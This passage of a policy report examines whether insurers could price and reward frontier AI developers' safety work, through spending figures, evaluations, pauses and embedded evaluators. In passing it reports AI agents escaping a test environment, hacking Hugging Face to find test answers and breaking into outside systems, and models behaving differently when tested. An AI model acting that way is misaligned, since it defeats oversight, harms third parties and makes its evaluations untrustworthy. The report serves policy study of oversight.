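The interviews are good evidence that insurers try to change police behaviour, but weak evidence that they succeed. Insurers have a reason to say their advice works, and interviews can't show how many shootings or beatings there would have been without it. Comparing insured towns with self-insured cities would not settle the question either, because big cities differ from small towns in many ways that affect policing.

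Rappaport also found that insurers have trouble regulating some kinds of police misconduct. For wrongful convictions, they might get around this by checking whether a force records its interrogations, which they can't watch themselves. Rappaport suggested that insurers charge more to forces that don't record witness interviews on video. A recording would also give the insurer evidence if someone later sued.

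He warns that insurers who manage risk badly could make policing worse. An insurer wants to pay out less, which it could do by improving policing, but also by fighting claims harder or discouraging officers from writing down anything that might help a plaintiff.

### Do insurers regulate their customers?

Legal scholars disagree about how typical the Michigan result is. In an article for the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe insurers as private safety regulators. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require its customers to take it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win business from its rivals. It also gains more than anyone else when a customer becomes safer during a policy, because the customer has already paid the premium.

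Liability insurance transfers the loss from the customer to the insurer. This gives the insurer a motive to intervene, but it also causes moral hazard, because the customer now gains little from preventing an accident. Insurance increases safety overall only if the insurer does more to encourage care than the transfer of the loss does to discourage it.

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort insurers' tools into seven groups, including premiums, contract terms, claims handling, research and dealings with public regulators. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz do not deny that such tools exist, but they argue in their 2022 work that insurers' influence on safety is limited and uncommon.

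Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. For Ben-Shahar and Logue, an insurer acts as a regulator when it finds precautions and gets customers to adopt them, so contracts, price lists and inspection programmes all support their case. Abraham and Schwarcz's objection to counting deductibles implies a stricter test, under which an insurer must make its customers safer than they would have been if they had faced the liability themselves.

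Rappaport's interviews can satisfy the first standard but not the second. The Michigan study comes closer, because it measures leaks and not just insurers' activities, and its data link the improvement to the kind of old tanks that insurers charged most to cover. A sceptic could still point out that federal law made owners insure their tanks and set standards for them, and that almost any private policy would compare well with a state fund that charged everyone the same small fee. The car study, if its estimates are right, supports Abraham and Schwarcz, because car insurers have long used several of the tools on Baker and Swedloff's list, but newly insured drivers still seem to have become less careful.

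The pattern fits the theory reasonably well. The clearest improvement came where a few visible features predicted most of the danger and insurers based premiums on them. The best evidence of moral hazard comes from driving, where insurers could not see much of the relevant care. But the activities differ and researchers measured them in different ways, so the contrast between them is much weaker evidence than the comparison between Michigan and Illinois. Nobody has shown whether insurers make injurers safer in general.

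### From petrol stations to AI developers

The Michigan owners responded to a premium based on the age and construction of their tanks, without needing an insurer to watch them every day, even though the gain from replacing three tanks early was only a few hundred dollars. A frontier developer would presumably respond to a large enough discount too, but it is harder for an insurer to know what to give the discount for.

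Insurers and engineers had plenty of experience with tanks. Michigan's stations had roughly 1,700 leaks a year in the early 1990s. A study of several hundred sites in California found that more than 75% of leaks were in tanks or pipes over 15 years old, which engineers could explain because steel takes years to corrode. An insurer could therefore charge more for an old steel tank with some confidence that it was more dangerous.

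Catastrophic AI accidents would provide very little evidence of this kind. In the worked example, an insurer would need about 430 years of records from developers doing standard safety work, and another 430 from developers doing none, to have an 80% chance of detecting the work's effect with a conventional statistical test. With five developers of each kind, collecting those records would take more than 80 years. The developers would have replaced their models many times by then, so the early records would be of little use in estimating the later risk.

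Insurers might learn from small losses, which are more common than catastrophes. Claims about bad advice or faulty code could soon reveal which developers are careful with ordinary products. But that would help with catastrophes only if the same habits prevented both kinds of loss. A small leak from a worn tank might warn of a larger one, but a model that gives customers few wrong answers could still help someone attack a power grid.

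Insurers may also have less bargaining power over AI developers because there are so few of them. A Michigan insurer could refuse one petrol station and lose very little premium income. An insurer that refused one of five frontier developers might lose a fifth of its business in that market, and a rival could win the customer by asking fewer questions. With so few customers, however, an insurer could study each one closely, which would have cost too much for a petrol station paying $1,350 a year.

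Refusing cover worked in Michigan because the law made insurance a condition of staying open. Without such a law, a rich developer is more like a large city that pays its own claims. Anthropic could pay for the $1,000m accident itself, and might prefer that to accepting an insurer's demands. It would then keep the incentive that liability creates, so the insurer's lack of leverage would not make the developer less careful. A poorer developer with demanding business customers would be less free to turn an insurer down.

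The state funds are a more direct warning about the government backstop that some in the industry want. The funds required owners to meet federal safety standards, but officials enforced this poorly. William Foskett of the Environmental Protection Agency explained to Yin and colleagues that owners and legislators tended to regard payment as an entitlement. Withholding money from a careless owner would also have left the pollution in the ground. A government that promised to compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe would face the same difficulty. It could hardly refuse to pay them because the developer had skipped a test. It would instead have to charge careless developers more beforehand or recover the money from them afterwards.

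## What can an insurer see of a frontier developer's safety work?

An insurer of a frontier developer would want evidence that is as easy to check as the age of a petrol tank and predicts accidents as well. The insurer could look at what the developer spends on safety, how its models perform in tests, and whether it holds back models that seem dangerous.

Developers publish some information about their safety work and could agree to give insurers more as a condition of cover. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley already ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS still considers lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers cannot tell whether the controls a customer claims to have exist.

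CSIS is mainly concerned with businesses that use AI, but developers present the same problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a security blogger's reading of the disclosure, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If an insurer had asked during those months whether the filters covered all traffic, Anthropic might honestly have said yes, in which case penalties for lying on an application form would not have helped.

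### Safety spending

Anthropic's draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave no cost figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

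Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026, provides the closest thing to a safety budget. It proposes measuring how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In a sample week, 13–20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative, because computing that advanced both safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

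Journalists disagreed about another number in the same post. Soni reports that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives the same account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12% as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, whatever its purpose. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says both percentages went to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work. An insurer would need to know what each percentage measures before it could use them.

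The insurer would also need to convert the share into a dollar amount. Anthropic reported $8.95bn of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of that had been spent on research, and the 6% share had held throughout, safety computing would have cost $537m. The true amount was presumably much lower, because the $8.95bn includes the cost of running Claude for customers. Salaries would be an additional expense.

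OpenAI's only comparable figure is a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in August 2024 to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, had already claimed that the company was not keeping this commitment. Google does not appear to have published a comparable share. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, 20% of all computing and 6% of research computing are shares of different totals, so an insurer could not use them to rank the two companies.

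An insurance policy could require much better records, including accounts, staff lists and a log of every large computing job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of AI research that companies and outsiders could track, including how spending is divided between computing and people. Evidence of how far AI has automated research currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

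Even with better records, someone would still have to decide which work counts as safety. An accountant can confirm that a developer paid for a computing job, but an engineer has to judge whether the job was safety work. Some work serves more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. If a developer uses 6% of its research computing purely for safety and another 10% for work that serves safety and capability equally, it could raise its reported safety share to 16% by counting all the shared work, without changing anything it does. It could also raise its count of safety staff by reclassifying the engineers who train models to follow instructions as safety researchers.

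Safety's share of research computing can also fall while safety computing grows. If a developer increased its safety computing by half but doubled all its other research computing, the safety share would fall from 6% to about 4.6%.

Even if a developer reported its safety spending honestly, an insurer could not tell from the figure what the money achieved. The developer could spend $20m on research that makes no difference for ten years, and the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters would not have shown up in its accounts.

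### Evaluations

Evaluations come closer to measuring the result of safety work. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it rates the dangers its models pose. According to rud.is, two of the four ratings in the August 2026 report got worse, but neither rose above "low". An insurer needs a more precise estimate to set a premium. In the worked example, accident risks of 3% and 10% a year might both count as low, but their fair premiums differ by $70m.

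Outsiders check some of this work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of automating AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic relied on a survey about the use of its models that was too small and vaguely worded to show much about overall risk. An insurer reading only Anthropic's report might have missed this weakness.

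METR's reviews also show what access an expert can get with a developer's agreement. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company as well as a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. An insurer could make cover conditional on seeing the developer's private report.

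It is unclear how well a model's test results predict harm. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says results vary more when testers move from a single model to many agents working together. Both spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

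In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute complained that many tests for deliberate misbehaviour by AI models rested on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Researchers who run such tests reply that they want to find out what a model is capable of at its worst. That is a reasonable aim, but an insurer can't tell from the results how often a model will behave that way.

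Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic admitted in its draft prospectus that this possibility places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Models from careful and careless developers could then both pass an insurer's tests. The discount in the earlier audit example depended on how often each kind of developer passed, and nobody knows those rates for a real evaluation of a frontier model.

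Some results would also come too late. CBS News reports that Anthropic acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

An insurer might learn more from daily records of a safeguard's performance than from a test before release. Anthropic says an automatic monitor checks every action its agents take on its main internal platform. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, out of more than a billion, according to Mint. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human. An insurer could track these numbers from month to month. But if blocked actions halved, the agents might have become safer,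 or the monitor might have become worse at catching unsafe actions. To tell the difference, someone would have to attack the monitor, as METR did in March, according to its *Featured Research*.

### What underwriters want from a test

In June 2026, Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, looked at AI evaluations from an underwriter's point of view and concluded that they were not originally designed for underwriting (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, said insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Most published tests instead measure how well a model performs a fixed set of tasks.

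Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists the broker's objections in more detail. A model can score highly on a test and still invent facts or misread instructions. Developers increasingly train models on test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Models built to do well on the same narrow tests may fail in the same ways, and the tests do not measure this. No fixed set of tests or safeguards can anticipate everything users might ask. The best models all score close to 100% on some popular tests, so insurers can no longer use the results to tell good risks from bad.

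These objections apply most directly to tests of ability, such as science questions and programming exercises, and to insurers covering many businesses that use the same model. An insurer of the developer itself would care more about safety evaluations. But it would also need to know how often failures occur, and system cards seldom help estimate that for catastrophes. Insurers can estimate failure rates more easily for narrow products. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, which it evaluated first. An insurer can run such a tool on past applications and count its mistakes.

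Gallagher Re was also concerned about access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic had released only to a vetted group of partners because of its skill at hacking. The AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wanted wider access for independent evaluators. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said. Restricting access was a safety measure, but it also made Anthropic's safety effort harder to judge.

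Insurers that can't test a model might add a charge for uncertainty, but this would encourage care only if a developer could reduce the charge by letting someone test the model. Global Reinsurance reports that Pocock also warned that insurers could instead rely on a company's size and brand as signs of safety. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in better tests because it would benefit from a bigger AI insurance market. Its point about access is still strong, because developers have the most reason to restrict access to the models that could do the most damage.

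### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI paused some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In late September it said it would pause training of its most capable models because an agent had escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet. It also held back the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said Astra had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorisation", according to Hindustan Times.

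Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its work and, like OpenAI, asked METR to review what had happened. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its public prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

The public knows about these decisions only because the companies announced them or journalists found out. An insurer can see whether a model is on sale, but it can tell whether a training run has stopped only if the developer shows it the computing logs, which would not record the reason.

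An insurer needs to know why a developer held a model back, because the reason may not be the developer's own caution. The model might disappoint customers, the company might be short of computing power, or the government might have intervened. In 2026, the American government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. If an insurer had given a discount for every delay, both companies would have received one for following a government order.

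To give credit for a delay, the insurer also has to know when the developer would otherwise have released the model. A company could announce an ambitious date, miss it for ordinary reasons and describe the extra months as caution. Real delays are expensive, which gives the insurer some protection. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". But a developer can limit the expense by selling another model while it holds one back. OpenAI released a different model on 22 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

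A pause can be evidence of both good and bad safety work. OpenAI paused after its agents had escaped their limits, so an insurer could see both that the company was willing to stop and that its earlier controls had failed. A developer whose controls had always worked might have no pause to cite as evidence of its willingness to stop.

A model can cause harm even if its developer withholds it from customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. A developer that decides not to release a model can still use it internally, where it may write code and run experiments.

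The timing of a release also complicates the premium. Suppose all of the worked example's 5% yearly risk comes from one new model, and the developer delays its release by three months. That saves the insurer about $12.5m in expected claims during the current policy year. If the developer uses the time to repair a fault, later insurers benefit too; otherwise, the same risk returns when the model goes on sale. The first insurer saves the same amount either way, so it has little reason to find out whether the developer repaired anything unless it expects to renew the policy.

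A clause that forbids release until a named laboratory has run certain tests would avoid some of these questions, but it would cover only dangers that someone foresaw. It would not reward a developer that stops because an employee noticed something odd that the tests do not cover.

The table compares the three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What developers publish | What a contract could add | Who could verify it | How well it predicts harm |
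|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Occasional figures, such as Anthropic's 6% for one week | Accounts, staff lists, computing logs | Accountants for the totals, AI specialists for what counts as safety | Poorly, because the effect of the money is unknown |
| Evaluations | System cards, risk reports, some outside reviews | Unpublished results, staff interviews, access to restricted models | Specialist testers with the developer's cooperation | Better for common faults than for rare catastrophes |
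| Restraint | Announcements of pauses and delays | Test conditions for release, training logs, records of decisions | Anyone for public releases, only insiders for the reasons | Depends on whether the developer repairs the model and how it uses it meanwhile |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of this evidence is easier to judge from inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. That month both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

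Anthropic has so far gone further. Since October, six METR employees have had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can black out narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly without revealing what is missing. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague.

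Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. By contrast, METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models.

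OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
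- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but does not think it meets Altman's promise. The projects are short, OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to, and no assessor will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. That check would matter most to an insurer, which needs to know whether a developer does what it promised when it bought the policy. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also approve individual members of some teams. OpenAI says the assessors will get access to some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code and training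 data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Even good access does not guarantee a thorough inspection. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

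Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

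### Would insurers see the findings?

Insurers, like everyone else, will see what the evaluators publish. METR could publish a lot about its work at Anthropic, including its view of the company's practices as well as its models. At OpenAI, Apollo plans two public reports but can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those models may be among the most dangerous.

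The rest will probably stay private. The publicly described agreements cover what evaluators may tell the public, and none of the accounts mentions a right to brief an insurer. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. An insurer could not easily get METR's notes either, because the METR staff at Anthropic are bound by confidentiality agreements. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see those staff members' work.

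An insurer could require a developer to share every unpublished evaluation report as a condition of cover, and promise to keep the reports confidential. Developers with good reports would get a lower premium by agreeing, so the insurer might reasonably suspect those that refused. But a developer with nothing to hide could also refuse, to protect its trade secrets. For such cases, the insurer could accept a short signed statement from the evaluator on a few agreed points, such as whether the bioweapon filters cover all traffic. The policy's terms could also depend on a statement like this, which they could not do with a general opinion about risk.

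An insurer would need new findings at each renewal and notice of any serious change in between, but OpenAI's agreements with evaluators currently cover pilot projects lasting weeks or months. Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin a follow-up study, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, the part of a developer's restraint that outsiders currently find hardest to observe.

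## What happens when insurers reward the safety work they can see?

If an insurer gives a discount for the safety work it can check, such as filters, test reports and written procedures, a developer will probably do more of that work. The developer may take the staff and money for it from safety work the insurer cannot check.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when someone has two tasks and only one is measured. Their main example is teaching. Paying teachers according to test scores gives them a reason to drill what is on the test and spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking. It may also encourage cheating. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a state test to improve her rating.

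In the model, the agent divides its effort between measured and unmeasured work. If it is indifferent to risk, the best reward for another unit of measured work is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder unmeasured work gets as the agent does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The best reward is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best reward is closer to zero.

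Suppose an hour of visible safety work prevents $300 of expected harm and an hour of hidden work prevents $800. If each extra visible hour displaces a quarter of an hour of hidden work, expected harm falls by $100, so the best reward is $100 an hour. If it displaces half an hour, expected harm rises by $100, so the insurer would do better to offer no reward.

The effect reverses when one task makes the other easier. If a developer logs everything its AI agents do because an insurer rewards it, its engineers can also use those logs to investigate near misses. If each visible hour led to 15 extra minutes of hidden work, the best reward would be $500, more than the visible work is worth by itself.

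Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed payment can be best even when one task is easy to measure. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much attention the builder pays to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder finds effort on either task equally tiring, a bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put no effort into detail.

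This argument assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. The same applies to insurance, because a flat premium gives a fully insured developer no financial reason to do hidden safety work. Keeping discounts small protects that work only if the developer would do it anyway, out of conviction or fear for its reputation. The argument also assumes that visible and hidden safety work compete for something scarce, such as the time of the few researchers who could do either. A developer with time to hire more people may not have to choose.

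### Passing the audit without doing the work

A developer may also spend money just to look careful. In the earlier audit example, a developer that did standard safety work passed 90% of the time, and one that did none passed 30% of the time. Suppose the developer that does no safety work can raise its pass rate to 85% by spending $5m on appearances, such as polished paperwork and practice on the auditor's tests. Its chance of an accident stays at 10%. The insurer still provides full cover and charges $86m after a failed audit and $46m after a pass.

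| What the developer does | Cost | Chance of passing | Average premium | Developer's total cost | Insurer's expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 30% | $74m | $74m | $100m |
| Appearances | $5m | 85% | $52m | $57m | $100m |
| Standard work | $20m | 90% | $50m | $70m | $50m |

The developer spends money on appearing safe, and the insurer loses $48m a year on average. Once the insurer realises this, it has to charge $134m after a failure and $94m after a pass to break even. The developer still spends on appearing safe, and its total cost is now $105m. A flat premium of $100m would lead to the same number of accidents and save the $5m spent on appearing safe.

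A larger discount does not help much. Standard work costs $15m more than work done only for appearances and raises the chance of passing the audit by only five percentage points, so it pays only if the discount exceeds $300m, six times the $50m of expected harm the work prevents. Careful developers that failed the audit by bad luck would then pay more than $300m extra.

The insurer could combine the discount with a retention, since looking safe doesn't reduce the accident losses the developer has to pay. With the original $40m discount, the developer does standard work if it retains more than $260m of the loss, compared with $400m without the discount. The discount helps because a developer that skipped the work would spend $5m on appearances, so the real work costs only $15m more. If careful developers also had to spend $5m on paperwork to pass, the retention would have to exceed $360m.

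### What cyber insurers reward

The closest real case is cyber insurance. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which precautions worked and then offer discounts for them, but this never happened.

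Cyber insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires about whether a company encrypts its data, updates its software and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can honestly answer yes to every question and still be easy to hack. It may have set up the encryption badly, or forgotten to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff report that most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earns little or no discount. Some insurers refuse to cover companies that lack certain controls, which gives companies a reason to have those controls but much less reason to make them work well.

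For years insurers also had little evidence about which controls prevented losses. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a report from Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, compared organisations' answers to a questionnaire with the company's records of cyber claims. The best predictor was automated hardening, software that applies secure settings to servers and operating systems. Organisations that used it were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that did not, according to a Marsh McLennan press release (2023), which calls the result surprising. A Marsh McLennan executive told Computer Weekly that underwriters commonly require all the main controls in the study.

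The study is good evidence that questionnaires contain useful information, but weaker evidence that hardening prevents attacks, because organisations that automate their security settings may also have better engineers. If so, a company's answer about hardening would predict attacks less well once insurers gave a discount for it, since badly run companies would buy the software too. Marsh McLennan also earns money from selling cyber insurance and advice.

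A later Marsh McLennan study suggests that the type of safeguard behind a "yes" also matters. TechIntelPro reports that a breach was 9% less likely with multi-factor authentication designed to resist phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords) than with the standard type.

### Lawyers and breach investigations

Insurers could study the cyberattacks they cover to learn which precautions failed. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers hinder this, drawing on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

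An insured company that discovers an attack usually calls a hotline, often run by a law firm. A lawyer then hires the technical investigators, partly because American law may protect their findings from disclosure if they are helping a lawyer give legal advice. To strengthen the case for that protection, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and restrict which of the company's staff can see the findings. Increasingly, they also ask investigators not to write a final report.

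*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) quotes a lawyer who used to get a written report in about 75% of cases. After a court ruling about a report on a breach at the bank Capital One, the lawyer went without one in more than 75% of cases. An investigator described a long argument over whether a report could say that a server "was vulnerable".

As a result, insurers learn little from the claims they pay. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. Insurers mostly accept this because they would pay for any lawsuit that the report helped a plaintiff win. Some also fear that demanding more information would drive customers away. The saving on lawsuits is immediate, while the benefit of knowing how the attack happened comes later and is hard to measure. An underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues that, after heavy ransomware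 losses in 2020, the insurer rebuilt its pricing model from the underwriter's own understanding and "not from real data".

The interviews are convincing about what lawyers do, since many of the lawyers described it themselves, but they cannot show how many attacks resulted. Woods and colleagues did not trust participants to isolate the effect on security, and some participants saw no harm. Their paper and the one by Schwarcz and colleagues share authors and some interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. *Lessons Lost* also credits insurers with helping small companies that have no plan for an attack, by giving them a hotline and access to investigators at prices the insurer has already negotiated.

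### What AI developers might neglect

Nobody has measured how insurance discounts change a frontier developer's safety work. The table separates what people have observed or argued from what one would have to infer.

| Safety work | Likely effect of discounts | Existing evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters | More | Cyber insurers require visible controls; Anthropic's bioweapon filters had a gap for eleven months | Developers would install filters and check their coverage less carefully |
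| Documentation | More | Advisers recommend audit trails to companies that may lose AI cover | Developers would write more without investigating more |
| Benchmark scores | Higher | Gallagher Re says developers increasingly train models on test material | A discount for high scores would encourage this |
| Long-term alignment research | Less | Economic argument that developers already do too little | Visible work would take some of the researchers |
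| Internal dissent | Less of it in writing | Lawyers discourage written criticism after cyberattacks | Lawyers would do the same at AI developers |
| Caution about releases | Less | Outsiders can see some delays but often not the reasons | Developers would put their effort into work that earns a discount |

Riedenstein (2025) reports in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that business advisers are telling companies to keep audit trails, list their AI systems and pay for independent tests in case insurers withdraw cover. She welcomes this, because researchers had long recommended similar measures with little success. But the advice is for companies that use AI, and a frontier developer could follow it without making its most dangerous model any safer.

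An article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, is a public good and that liability alone cannot ensure enough of it. Trout similarly argues that each developer pays the full cost of its research while its rivals share the benefits. A discount for visible safety work could make the shortage of alignment research worse. An insurer that sells one-year policies also has no financial reason to reward research that may reduce accidents in ten years.

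Trout thinks an insurer that covered most frontier developers could help, because it would benefit when one developer's research made the others safer. Similarly, an insurer that covers every house in a neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing one of them than the owner does, because the neighbours' houses become safer too. The argument is reasonable for research that soon reduces risk, but the insurer would pay for more speculative work only if it expected to keep those customers for a long time.

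The concern that insurance could discourage internal dissent rests on evidence from cyber insurance. A memo warning that a model is unsafe might prevent an accident, but if the company releases the model anyway, the memo would help victims sue. An insurer that pays the damages would have the same reason as a cyber insurer to prefer that nobody put the warning in writing. It would also have a reason to want the company to heed the warning, and no study shows which reason would matter more at an AI developer.

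### Will AI insurance repeat the pattern?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that if the law makes AI companies liable for more harm, the companies will buy more insurance, so insurers will largely decide which safeguards save the companies money. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers won't have enough data to decide well, because companies rarely have to report AI incidents and the technology changes quickly. Most insurers also don't employ the technical experts needed to judge a customer's safeguards, and experts disagree about which AI safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and customers will press insurers to keep inspections light, as they have in cyber insurance.

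Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to fall back on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. Pricing this way may keep the insurer solvent, but customers may learn that safety work will not reduce their premiums. Insurers might also require "symbolic safeguards" that reduce the risk of a lawsuit without making the AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer governments to require incident reports, audits and tests, although they admit that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

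They allow for exceptions, such as narrow AI tools and self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and fairly common.

Their main prediction is that premiums will not depend on safety work. A fully insured developer then could not earn a discount through safety work, so the pricing would not distort its choice between visible and hidden work, but it would not encourage either. Requiring symbolic safeguards would be worse if the developer took researchers away from useful work to provide them.

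Several replies draw on the same history. Riedenstein credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication standard. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a response to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) says that cyber insurers now agree on requiring it, along with software that detects attacks on individual computers. A proxy can therefore be useful if it provides some protection even when the customer adopts it only to get the policy. Neither author compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so many insured companies might have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway.

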